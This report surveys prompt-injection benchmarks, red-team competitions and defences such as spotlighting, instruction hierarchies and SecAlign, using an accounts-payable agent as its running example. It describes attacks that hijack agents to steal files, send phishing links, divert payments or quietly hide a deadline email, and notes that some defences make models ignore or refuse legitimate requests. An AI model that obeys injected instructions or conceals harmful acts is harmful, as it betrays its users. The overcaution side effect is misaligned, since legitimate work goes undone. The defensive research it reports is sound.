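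Two suites from October 2026 resemble a business more closely, but neither mainly tests injection. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) describes 555 tasks on simulated customer records. Each underlying workflow specifies what the agent should and must not change, so the check can catch an agent that completes its task but also changes something it shouldn't. Adversarial tasks are one category, alongside routine work, ambiguous requests and requests that company policy forbids.

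*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) gives ordinary requests to agents that use the tools of real products, and measures what they say and do when they can't or shouldn't do the work as requested. Both code and human reviewers grade every run. A good result can't replace an injection test, because an agent that handles a clerk's mistaken request well might still obey malicious instructions in a supplier's email. A company could estimate its own risk better by planting hostile invoices in a copy of its workflow and checking the simulated payments.

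### How new attacks changed the result on the same suite

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a study of how much an AgentDojo score depends on the attack. The institute tested Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models that best resisted AgentDojo's attacks.

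The institute's staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute wrote attacks for this particular model. They developed the attacks on a random sample of the workspace tasks and measured them on other workspace tasks, so that fitting an attack to the scoring tasks could not inflate the result. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need detailed knowledge of a company's systems.

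The model was the same in both measurements. The 11% was an accurate score for attacks the developer could have known about, but a very poor forecast of what a few skilled people would achieve. One study of one older model can't establish how large this gap is today, but it does mean we can't infer from a near-zero score on AgentDojo's public attack, such as GPT-5.4's, how the model would do against attacks written for it.

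The staff also fixed bugs in AgentDojo's cases and added more serious goals for the attacker, including running a program from an untrusted source, stealing all of a user's cloud files, and emailing a personalised phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet. The average success rate was 57% across five goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. This average gives the harmless email the same weight as the ransom demand. CAISI warns that data theft can deserve attention even if it rarely succeeds, and singles out running a malicious program as both likely to succeed and highly damaging.

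### What repetition does to a small percentage

A model can respond differently to the same text on different runs, so an attack that fails once may work when repeated. When CAISI tried each of those attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

Suppose that each attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and that attempts are independent. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

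1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An attack that rarely works is therefore still a serious threat to an accounts office if the attacker can send more emails for free.

But the formula requires the success rate for a single scenario, and published figures are usually averages over many. If half the scenarios are immune and the others each have *p* = 2%, the average is still 1%. After 100 attempts per scenario, the attacker has succeeded at least once in 0.5 × (1 − 0.98^100), or about 43%, of the scenarios. The table compares these two cases with an extreme one.

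| Scenarios behind the 1% average | 1 attempt each | 10 attempts each | 100 attempts each | 1,000 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All have *p* = 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| Half are immune, half have *p* = 2% | 1% | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
| 99% are immune, 1% always fail | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

An average success rate of 1% per attempt is thus compatible with anything from a 1% to a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The 63% figure assumes that every attempt has an equal chance of success. It is the maximum for an attacker who repeats the same attack, but one who learns from failures and sends better emails could exceed it. The chance may also be lower if the company notices a suspicious message and blocks the sender long before the hundredth attempt.

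The CAISI result shows that real scenarios vary widely in how hard they are to attack. If each attempt had a 57% chance of success in every scenario, the chance of an agent resisting 25 independent attempts would be less than one in a hundred million, and the success rate after 25 attempts would have been practically 100%. It was 80%, so some scenarios must have been far harder to attack than the average suggests.

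Hofer and colleagues published both kinds of figure for GPT-5. They took 80 cases from AgentDojo and had GPT-5 itself write and revise the attacks. In one version it tailored attacks to each case, and in the other it wrote general attacks meant to work on many. They made four attempts to produce an attack and ran each resulting attack six times, for 24 runs per case.

| Type of attack | Successful runs | Cases with at least one success | Forecast if all cases were equally vulnerable |
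|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored | 4.5% | about 14% | 67% |
| General | 4.7% | 30% | 69% |

The two attacks succeeded in almost the same share of runs, but the general attack succeeded at least once in about twice as many cases. Both reached far fewer cases than the equal-chance forecast in the last column, so GPT-5's weakness was concentrated in a minority of cases. In the cases where each attack worked at all, the tailored attack worked in about a third of runs and the general attack in about a sixth. A thief targeting one particular company would prefer the tailored attack if they knew the company was among the vulnerable ones, and the general attack if they didn't know.

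The average success rate is the right starting point for an attacker who doesn't care which company pays. Suppose that half of all companies are immune and the rest have *p* = 2%. An email to a randomly chosen company then has a 1% chance of success, so sending one to each of 100 such companies has a 63% chance of at least one success. Sending 100 emails to one randomly chosen company has only a 43% chance. If a security team reports only the average, a company worried about an attacker who keeps trying can't work out its risk from that figure.

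### Comparing published figures

Two studies can report different attack success rates for the same model on the same suite. With no defence, GPT-4.1 has an average attack success rate of 47.0% in *Kairos* and 54.9% in the tool-result test by Sakib and colleagues. The second study added a tool that the attacker controlled and used 45 banking cases instead of the original suite's 144. Neither number is wrong, but the difference between them is not evidence about GPT-4.1.

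The averaging method also affects the result. The 47.0% figure gives each environment equal weight, so the Slack cases (88.6%) count as much as the workspace cases (35.0%), though the original suite had more than twice as many workspace cases. Weighting the same results by the original number of cases gives about 43%. The suite has also grown, from 629 combinations in 2024 to more than 900 in the version Hofer and colleagues describe. Choices like these could account for all of a ten-percentage-point gap between two models in different papers.

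Comparisons within a single study avoid most of the problem, if the attack and the route match the ones a company expects to face. Converting a rate per attempt into a rate per scenario still requires the result of every run. Debenedetti and colleagues released all the model outputs with their code, so anyone can recount the 2024 results by attempt, by case or by attacker's goal.

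## Success rates under skilled and repeated attack

CAISI's testers raised the attack success rate against one model from 11% to 81% by writing attacks specifically for that model. Gray Swan, a company that builds attack tests for AI systems, has since run competitions in which much larger groups attack many models at once for prize money. AI developers now test new models with attacks collected in these competitions.

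### Two public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers, that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants attacked anonymised agents with simulated tools, in settings such as finance, healthcare and customer support. They could message an agent as its user or plant text in the data it read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second competition, which allowed only planted text.

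| | 2025 competition | 2026 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| What counted as success | The agent broke a stated policy | The agent did the harmful act and, in most scenarios, its final answer gave no sign of it |

About 3.4% of attempts succeeded in the first competition and 3.2% in the second. The second competition had a harder goal and used different models, so the similar rates don't mean that models had stopped improving.

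In 2025 participants got every model to commit every type of violation at least once. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. These rates are higher than 3.4%, probably because a session can include several attempts. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, the category closest to an unauthorised payment, where indirect attacks succeeded in 36.8% of sessions and direct ones in 4.2%. Participants chose what to attack and how, so some of the gap may reflect easier targets. But we would also expect such a gap if refusal training mainly teaches models to be wary of users' requests.

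In 2026 the overall attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all models, the rate was highest, at 4.8%, for agents that called tools, as the accounts-payable agent does. It was 3.1% for agents that operated a screen and 2.5% for coding agents.

The organisers gave attackers several advantages. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Gray Swan also asked vendors to turn off any filters around the models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The rates don't cover attacks over several exchanges, which a patient supplier could attempt by email.

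Both competitions had sponsors with a stake in the results. Anthropic proposed the second one, commented on its design and the paper, and had the best-performing models. The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant, so attackers probably didn't go easier on Claude.

### Whether the user could have noticed

In one 2026 scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. An attacker's message, disguised as marketing, makes the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

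In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful act, and a language model then judged whether the agent's final answer hid it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful act in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the second check, giving an overall success rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of the attempts that passed the first check also passed the second, so its overall success rate of 0.5% implies that it carried out the harmful act in roughly 2% of attempts.

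The 2% matters more to an accounts office, because a payment to a thief is a loss even if the agent mentions it afterwards. An early warning might still let the bank stop the transfer. The 0.5% indicates how often the agent's answer would have given the clerk no warning. The clerk could check the log of tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

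### Attacks that work on more than one model

An attacker often doesn't know which model a company uses. To see how much this matters, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others.

Attacks that beat a resistant model often worked on weaker ones. The 44 attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. But attacks that beat Alibaba's Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zou and colleagues found the same asymmetry a year earlier, and also found that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses.

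A skilled attacker could therefore develop an attack against the most resistant model available and use it against companies without knowing which models they use. In the 2026 collection, a single participant wrote a family of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

The attacks also worked on models that participants had never tried. Zou and colleagues built a benchmark from 4,700 successful attacks and ran it on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition. With one attack per scenario, models broke their policies in 20–60% of scenarios. With ten, most models did so in close to 100%. These rates are much higher than the competition's because the benchmark leaves out failed attempts. They apply to an attacker who already has a collection of proven attacks.

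### What developers publish

Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 model since followed by Opus 5.5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a separate result for Anthropic's browser agent. The OpenAI figures come from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The figures for Google's Gemini 4 models come from Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of independent tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes the tracker.

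| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Safeguards | Who ran the test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Coding, tool use and screen use | 1 | Unclear | Gray Swan benchmark, published by Anthropic | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Coding, tool use and screen use | 15 | Unclear | Gray Swan benchmark, published by Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | Unclear | Unclear | Published by Anthropic | 0% |
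| GPT-6 Astra | Coding, tool use and screen use | 15 | On | Gray Swan, published by OpenAI | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | Rate per query | Unclear | OpenAI | 0.21% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Indirect injection | 15 | Unclear | Gray Swan | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Indirect injection | 15 | Unclear | Gray Swan | 2.5% |

The table can't be used to rank developers, even where the setting and number of attempts look the same. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, Anthropic's system card reports a success rate of 20.0% for 15 attempts on Gray Swan's attacks, while OpenAI's reports 27.0%. According to TechFeed, Anthropic's test used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. OpenAI's used 1,810 attacks from two rounds of competition. The difference of seven percentage points between the two results for Sol is larger than the difference between Astra and Opus 5 in the table.

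The tracker allows a fairer comparison because Gray Swan tests all the models itself. The two Gemini 4 models did best, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Claude models were close behind. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests and controls the conclusions. It developed some of its other tests with Nvidia, but Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL came last at 94.3%, so there is no obvious sign that the partnership helped Nvidia's score.

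In OpenAI's version of the 15-attempt measure, Gray Swan replayed attacks from earlier competitions, which people had written for older models. It estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attacks would work, then averaged across scenarios. Nobody revised the attacks after studying Astra's replies, so the measure is narrower than a test of 15 emails from a determined attacker who can adapt.

Developers may also have trained on similar attacks. After the 2026 competition, Gray Swan gave the participating developers the attacks against their own models and against open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) to help them improve resistance. If later benchmarks contain similar attacks, their scores will overstate how well a new model handles unfamiliar ones.

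The same concern applies more strongly to OpenAI's internal result. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI built because its latest models had saturated the commonly used tests. OpenAI used this approach both to train Astra and to test it, so the 0.21% success rate is good evidence that the training worked against that kind of attacker, but weaker evidence that it would work against a person who attacks differently.

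### Successive models on the same test

Comparing a developer's older and newer models on the same attacks avoids most of these problems. Each row below is a separate test, so the percentages are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's card, 15 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Claude Opus 5: 2.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's card, 15 attempts | GPT-5.5: 20.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0% |
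| Gray Swan benchmark in OpenAI's card, 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |
| Replay of 2026 competition attacks, 1 attempt each | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 45% | Gemini 3 Pro: 16% |
| Automated adaptive attack on an email assistant | Gemini 2.0: 99.8% | Gemini 2.5: 53.6% |

The last row comes from Google DeepMind's 2025 research, as SecurityWeek reported it. The attack, the only adaptive one in the table, generated many versions of its text and kept developing the promising ones. It still worked more than half the time after the improvement.

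All three developers' models became more resistant, though not with every release. OpenAI made almost no progress between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then cut the attack success rate by about two thirds with Astra. Some of that drop may come from safeguards, because OpenAI says the tested version of Astra had them enabled and doesn't say the same about Sol.

The Gemini replay is slightly unfair to the older model because the collection includes attacks that participants developed on Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas Gemini 3 Pro wasn't in the competition. But the collection holds at most nine attacks per model for each of 41 scenarios, so no more than 369 of the 2,679 were written for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of those succeeded, the rest would still have succeeded about 36% of the time, so Gemini 3 Pro's 16% is a real improvement on these attacks.

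The evidence for an improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is weaker than it looks from the percentages. If the 28 scenarios have equal weight, Opus 4.8's average of 5.5% is equivalent to about one and a half scenarios that always fail, and Opus 5's 2.0% to about half of one, so the whole gain could come from fixing a single scenario.

Comparing results from different system cards can make a newer model look worse. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment failed. For Opus 4.8, a later model, it reported that single attack attempts in coding tasks succeeded 7.03% of the time, or 2.09% with safeguards. The Opus 4.8 tests used an adaptive automated attacker built by Gray Swan. Opus 4.8 may be easier to attack, but a stronger attacker or harder scenarios could also explain the higher rate.

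VentureBeat's headline attack success rate for Opus 4.8 in a browser was 31% before safeguards, when professional attackers tried 129 web environments that Anthropic had held out of training. The 0% for Opus 5 also covers 129 scenarios. The drop is a large improvement in a few months if the attackers and safeguards were the same, but if Anthropic measured the newer result with safeguards on, the software around the model accounts for part of it.

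### The 14-model study

*Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026), a 15 October article on the trade site eSecurity Planet, presents a method drawn from a study of 14 models. Salbego calls the method adaptive and "isolated-variable". Both features address weaknesses in the tests above, but they are awkward to combine.

An adaptive test revises its attacks in response to the model, as a real attacker would, so the model gets no credit for resisting text it may have seen in training. Changing only one variable at a time, as Sakib and colleagues did with the location of the attack text, lets the tester attribute any difference in the result to that variable.

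An adaptive attacker soon writes different text for each model, which makes models hard to compare. If one model does better than another, it could be more resistant, or the attacker could have written weaker revisions against it. A tester can reduce this problem by using the same attacking program, starting point, goal and number of revisions for every model, while letting the text vary. Repeating the whole process several times would show how much of the difference is due to luck. A company reading these results needs to know how many revisions the attacker had, because the success rate after three revisions is a poor guide to the rate after 300.

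### Whether more capable models resist better

In AgentDojo's 2024 results, more capable models tended to be easier to attack. In the competitions, however, Dziemian and colleagues found that more capable models were slightly more resistant, with a correlation of −0.31 between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. With so few models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 30% of the time.

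A model's developer mattered more than its capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 had nearly equal science scores of around 85%, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. In similar comparisons from 2025, Zou and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were comparably capable but differed substantially in resistance, while GPT-4.5 was far more capable than GPT-4o but not proportionally more resistant.

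Among models from the same developer, the more capable one often resists attacks better. In the 2026 competition, the attack success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against the mid-range Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against the small Haiku 4.5. On the later benchmark in Anthropic's card, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.9% of the time against Sonnet 5. Models from one developer probably share much of their training, so these comparisons are the best available evidence that capability itself helps, but they come mostly from one company.

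Letting a model reason at length before it acts has had small and inconsistent effects. On the replayed attacks, Kimi K2 failed 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without. Zou and colleagues found a marginal benefit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a negligible one for o3-mini. Dziemian and colleagues disabled reasoning for most of their models to treat them equally, so the competition provides little evidence about how those models behave with it on.

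The tracker's results also suggest that more capable models are not automatically more resistant. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer open-weight model from Moonshot, against 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers may also lack the filters that a commercial provider adds. For choosing a model, a general capability ranking is a poor substitute for an injection test through the channel that outsiders can write to.

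### What remains after many attempts

The results for Claude Opus 4.5 show how much one model's score depends on the number and quality of attempts. The last three rows come from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, which The Decoder describes in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| What the figure counts | Attack success |
|---|---|
| All attempts in the 2026 competition, including failed drafts | 0.5% |
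| Replay of attacks that had beaten at least one model | 2.5% |
| One very strong attack | 4.7% |
| Up to 10 very strong attacks | 33.6% |
| Up to 100 very strong attacks | 63% |

As with CAISI's repeated attacks, the risk was concentrated in some cases. If each attempt had a 4.7% chance of success in every case, attacks would have succeeded in about 99% of cases after 100 attempts, but in more than a third of cases all 100 attempts failed.

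The competition results suggest the same. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 and succeeded about 60 times. Those successes covered 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, whereas successes spread at random would have covered about 30. Some of this clustering occurred because attackers did not spread their effort evenly, but no attempt succeeded in the other 24 scenarios.

Where a model is vulnerable, repeated attempts make an attack more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface, with extended reasoning on and no safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The model dates from February 2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

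Dziemian and colleagues found that total successes against every model rose roughly in proportion to attempts until the end of the competition. Successes would have become rarer if each model had only a few weaknesses and participants had used them up. The organisers removed exact duplicates but kept close variants, so part of the steady rise came from people reusing an attack that already worked.

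Low scores on replayed attacks can also encourage security vendors to look for harder tests. PromptArmor claims that its *FrontierBreach* benchmark, which uses long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, produced successful attacks on the leading models from every provider. PromptArmor sells AI security and benefits from showing that models remain vulnerable. It also says FrontierBreach is the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon, although Gray Swan's tracker lists a 2.5% attack success rate for Carbon. PromptArmor's broader claim is still consistent with the other evidence, since none of the general tests found a model that resisted every attack.

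### A low rate and a busy mailbox

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% attack success rate in Anthropic's tests with an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk, and the problem as unsolved. Whether the risk is meaningful for a particular company depends on how many hostile messages its agent receives, not on how many messages it reads in total.

If the accounts-payable agent reads 5,000 outside messages a month and one in 1,000 contains a competent injection, it faces 60 attacks a year. If each attack has a 0.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in the year is about 11%. At 0.5%, it is about 26%.

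This estimate depends mostly on the assumption that one in 1,000 messages contains an injection. Khodayari and colleagues found about eight injections per million web pages, most of them harmless. At that rate, the company's invoice mailbox would receive about one injection every two years, and a resistant model would almost certainly ignore it. Nobody has published a comparable count for business email, and a company targeted by thieves could receive far more injections than average.

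Such an attacker can also practise where the company can't see the failed attempts, because anyone can rent the same commercial model and build a rough copy of an accounts-payable agent. The company might then receive only the one email that worked on the copy, so a limit on suspicious emails from one sender would not help much.

Practicing attacks can also be inexpensive. The 2026 competition had a prize pool of $40,000, or less than $5 for each successful attack. Participants also competed for reputation and enjoyment, so a criminal might have to pay more, but a single diverted invoice could pay for a lot of work.

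Repeating a successful attack is easier than finding one. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks on the model they had originally beaten, the attacks worked again at least half the time, even on the resistant Claude and GPT models. A thief whose fake invoice gets paid can send another with the same text and a new reference number, and the chance that it works is closer to one in two than one in 200. If the agent reports both payments as routine, the company may not discover the first until the real supplier asks for its money.

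## Training and filtering models to ignore injected instructions

The accounts-payable agent has to read its mail, so some hostile text will reach the model. Developers try to reduce the chance that the model obeys it by marking untrusted text, training the model, and screening text with separate classifiers. All of these can lower the success rate of an attack, but they have drawbacks, such as extra processing and genuine invoices that never get paid.

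### Marking untrusted text

The simplest defence is a line in the system prompt telling the model not to follow any instructions in the document. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, found that this made almost no difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo. They tested three versions of an alternative, developed at Microsoft, in which software transforms the document before the model reads it and the system prompt explains the transformation.

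- Delimiting puts a special symbol before and after the document.
- Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, so "payment due Friday" becomes "payment^due^Friday".
- Encoding rewrites the document in a code such as base64, which the model has to decode as it works.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 synthetic documents, each with an injected instruction to reply with a single keyword. When the model summarised the documents without protection, 50–60% of attacks succeeded. Delimiting roughly halved the success rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. When the model answered questions about the documents instead, 8.0% of attacks succeeded with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

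Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four language benchmarks. Encoding lowered them sharply because the model made decoding mistakes, but GPT-4 performed well with encoded text on most of them. The benchmarks include judging whether a film review is positive, which a model can do even if it misreads a few characters. An accounts office would need a stricter test, because one wrong digit can send a payment to the wrong account.

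Attacks that ask for a keyword are also easier to resist than refined attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tests spotlighting and other defences against three programs that write and improve their own attacks. In the test, a simulated user asks Gemini 2.0 to summarise a meeting invitation. The attacker's text tries to make the model copy the user's passport number into the invitation, where the attacker can read it.

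The programs developed their attacks on an undefended model in the static test and on the defended model in the adaptive test. The table gives the success rate of whichever program did best.

| Defence | What it does | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100% | |
| Examples | Describes injection and shows examples before the untrusted text | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | Inserts marker tokens throughout the untrusted text | 75.2% | 82.4% |
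| Paraphrasing | Has another model reword the untrusted text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning | Tells the model, after the untrusted text, not to reveal private information | 5.8% | 10.8% |

A static test can be more misleading than the best program's results suggest. Against spotlighting, one of the other programs went from 18.0% to 82.4% when it could practise on the defended model.

Results for one model may not hold for the next. In an earlier static test on Gemini 1.5 Flash, spotlighting cut the attack success rate to 3% or less. However, the model returned nothing in up to 68% of attacked runs, which protects the passport number but leaves the user without a summary.

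The warning probably worked best because of its position. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 98.2% of the time when a description of injection attacks was in the system prompt, but 63.4% of the time when it came after the email. Adding an example there reduced the rate to 19.8%. However, moving the defensive text after the email lowered the quality score for summaries of harmless emails from 0.29 to as little as 0.12.

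The warning in the table also covers only the disclosure of private information, so it would not stop a payment to the wrong account. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it could also interfere when a user wants the agent to share private data with a trusted person.

### Ranking the sources of instructions

Marks help only if the model gives them enough weight, which depends on training. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank the system prompt above user messages, and user messages above tool results. The idea comes from operating systems, which stop ordinary programs from running commands reserved for the system's core. The OpenAI team thought language models were treating every instruction as if it came from the core.

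A lower-ranked instruction isn't necessarily an attack. If the system prompt sets up a car sales assistant, a customer who asks it to speak Spanish is making a reasonable request. A customer who tells it to sell a car for a dollar is not. The researchers therefore made two kinds of training example:

- For compatible instructions, they took a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish", split it up, and put the pieces at different ranks. They trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once.
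- For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if it could not continue.

Another model, trained by reinforcement learning, generated the injections for web search results. It earned a reward whenever it misled its target.

The model trained on these examples was up to 63% more robust on the main tests than a similar model trained without them. It was also up to 34% more robust against types of attack that the researchers withheld from training, including injections through tools other than a browser. The two models had comparable scores on general capability tests. The 63% gain was in protecting the system prompt from users, so it is weak evidence of how well an agent would resist instructions in hostile email. Describing the ranking in the system prompt without the training was much less effective.

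The trained model was more likely to refuse some harmless requests that resembled attacks. For agents, a more basic problem is that Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as one to ignore. The accounts-payable agent should act when a supplier writes "please use the new due date", but a model that had learned this rule too literally would ignore the request. The researchers left a finer rule for future work and expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks. Geng and colleagues and Balp-Straffon and colleagues have since found that other models apply such rankings of instructions inconsistently.

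*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and adds the severity of a violation to the training objective. For example, letting a tool result override a platform's safety rules counts as worse than a conflict between two low-ranking sources.

Even a fine-grained ranking depends on the software around the model to label each piece of text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training gives text in a privileged role more influence, whoever wrote it. In the planted-note attack, for example, if the software put the agent's notes in the system prompt, the supplier's false account number would have the highest rank, and a model with better hierarchy training would be more likely to use it.

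### Preference training on injected examples

*SecAlign* (2024) trains a model on pairs of good and bad answers. Each example starts with an ordinary task, such as giving a recipe for a dish named in the data. Software then adds an unrelated instruction to the data, perhaps a question about the history of yoga. The preferred answer is the recipe, and the rejected answer is the one about yoga. Nobody has to grade the answers, because the preferred one always responds to the user's instruction.

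The training method is direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

L = −log σ( β log [π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)] − β log [π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)] )

Here x is the input containing the injection, y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ is the rejected one. The probability of an answer is π under the model being trained and π₀ under the original model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely training keeps the model to its original behaviour.

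At the start of training, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and both logarithms are 0. Since σ(0) = 0.5, the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the recipe and halves that of the yoga answer, with β = 1, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to about 0.22.

SecAlign's loss rewards the model for preferring the right response but doesn't specify how it should tell the user's instruction from the injected one. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) found that a large Llama model trained with SecAlign had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, because the training examples always put the injected instruction at the end of the data. When an agent begins a task, the last instruction is the user's request, so the model often ignored it and produced nothing.

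Meta-SecAlign makes two changes. It puts about half of the injections at the beginning of the data, so the model can no longer recognize them by position. It also generates the preferred and rejected answers with the model itself before training, instead of with an older model, so the model isn't trained to imitate another model's style. The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Measure | Original model | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
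|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| WASP web tasks completed without an attack | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| Attack success, AgentDojo | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Attack success, InjecAgent | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Attack success, adaptive attack on text tasks | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

SecAlign's 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo is nearly meaningless, because an agent that completes only 6.2% of its tasks rarely does enough to be hijacked. The rise in utility with Meta-SecAlign is unusual. The original Llama model often failed to produce a usable tool call or repeated the same calls, and the training happened to fix both problems.

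Results for Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 model, are a better guide to how much the defense reduces task completion. Attack success on AgentDojo fell from 26.7% to 2.2%, while task completion fell from 89.7% to 87.6%, a difference of two tasks out of 97.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the model had merely learned to skip anything that looked like a command. They asked it to reword commands without carrying them out. The original Llama model did this correctly 19.8% of the time and the trained model 78.9%. An accounts agent needs this ability when it tells a clerk what a supplier has asked for.

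The adaptive attack still succeeded almost half the time. It requires access to the model's parameters. Anyone can download Meta-SecAlign's parameters, so an attacker could run it against a company that used the model. An attacker could not run it directly on a commercial model whose parameters are secret. Chen and colleagues report that other adaptive attacks also work against their model and conclude that they have not solved prompt injection.

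### Training against automated attackers

SecAlign's simulated injections are simple, unrelated requests. For Gemini 2.5, Shi and colleagues trained on attacks that had already beaten the model.

1. They created varied conversations in which an agent used different tools and had access to private information.
2. Their attacking programs produced thousands of injections that made the model do what the attacker wanted.
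3. They ran the attacked conversations again with the warning added, and kept the answers in which the model ignored the injection and did the user's task.
4. They trained the model to give those answers, and also used reinforcement learning.

They then used the attacking programs to develop new attacks on Gemini 2.5. The training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Attacking program | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
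|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%. Most of the improvement was against Beam Search, which produces odd strings of tokens. The other two programs write ordinary sentences, and TAP still nearly always succeeded with the calendar tool. A static test would have made Gemini 2.5 look much safer, since attacks developed on Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time against that model and 18% against Gemini 2.5.

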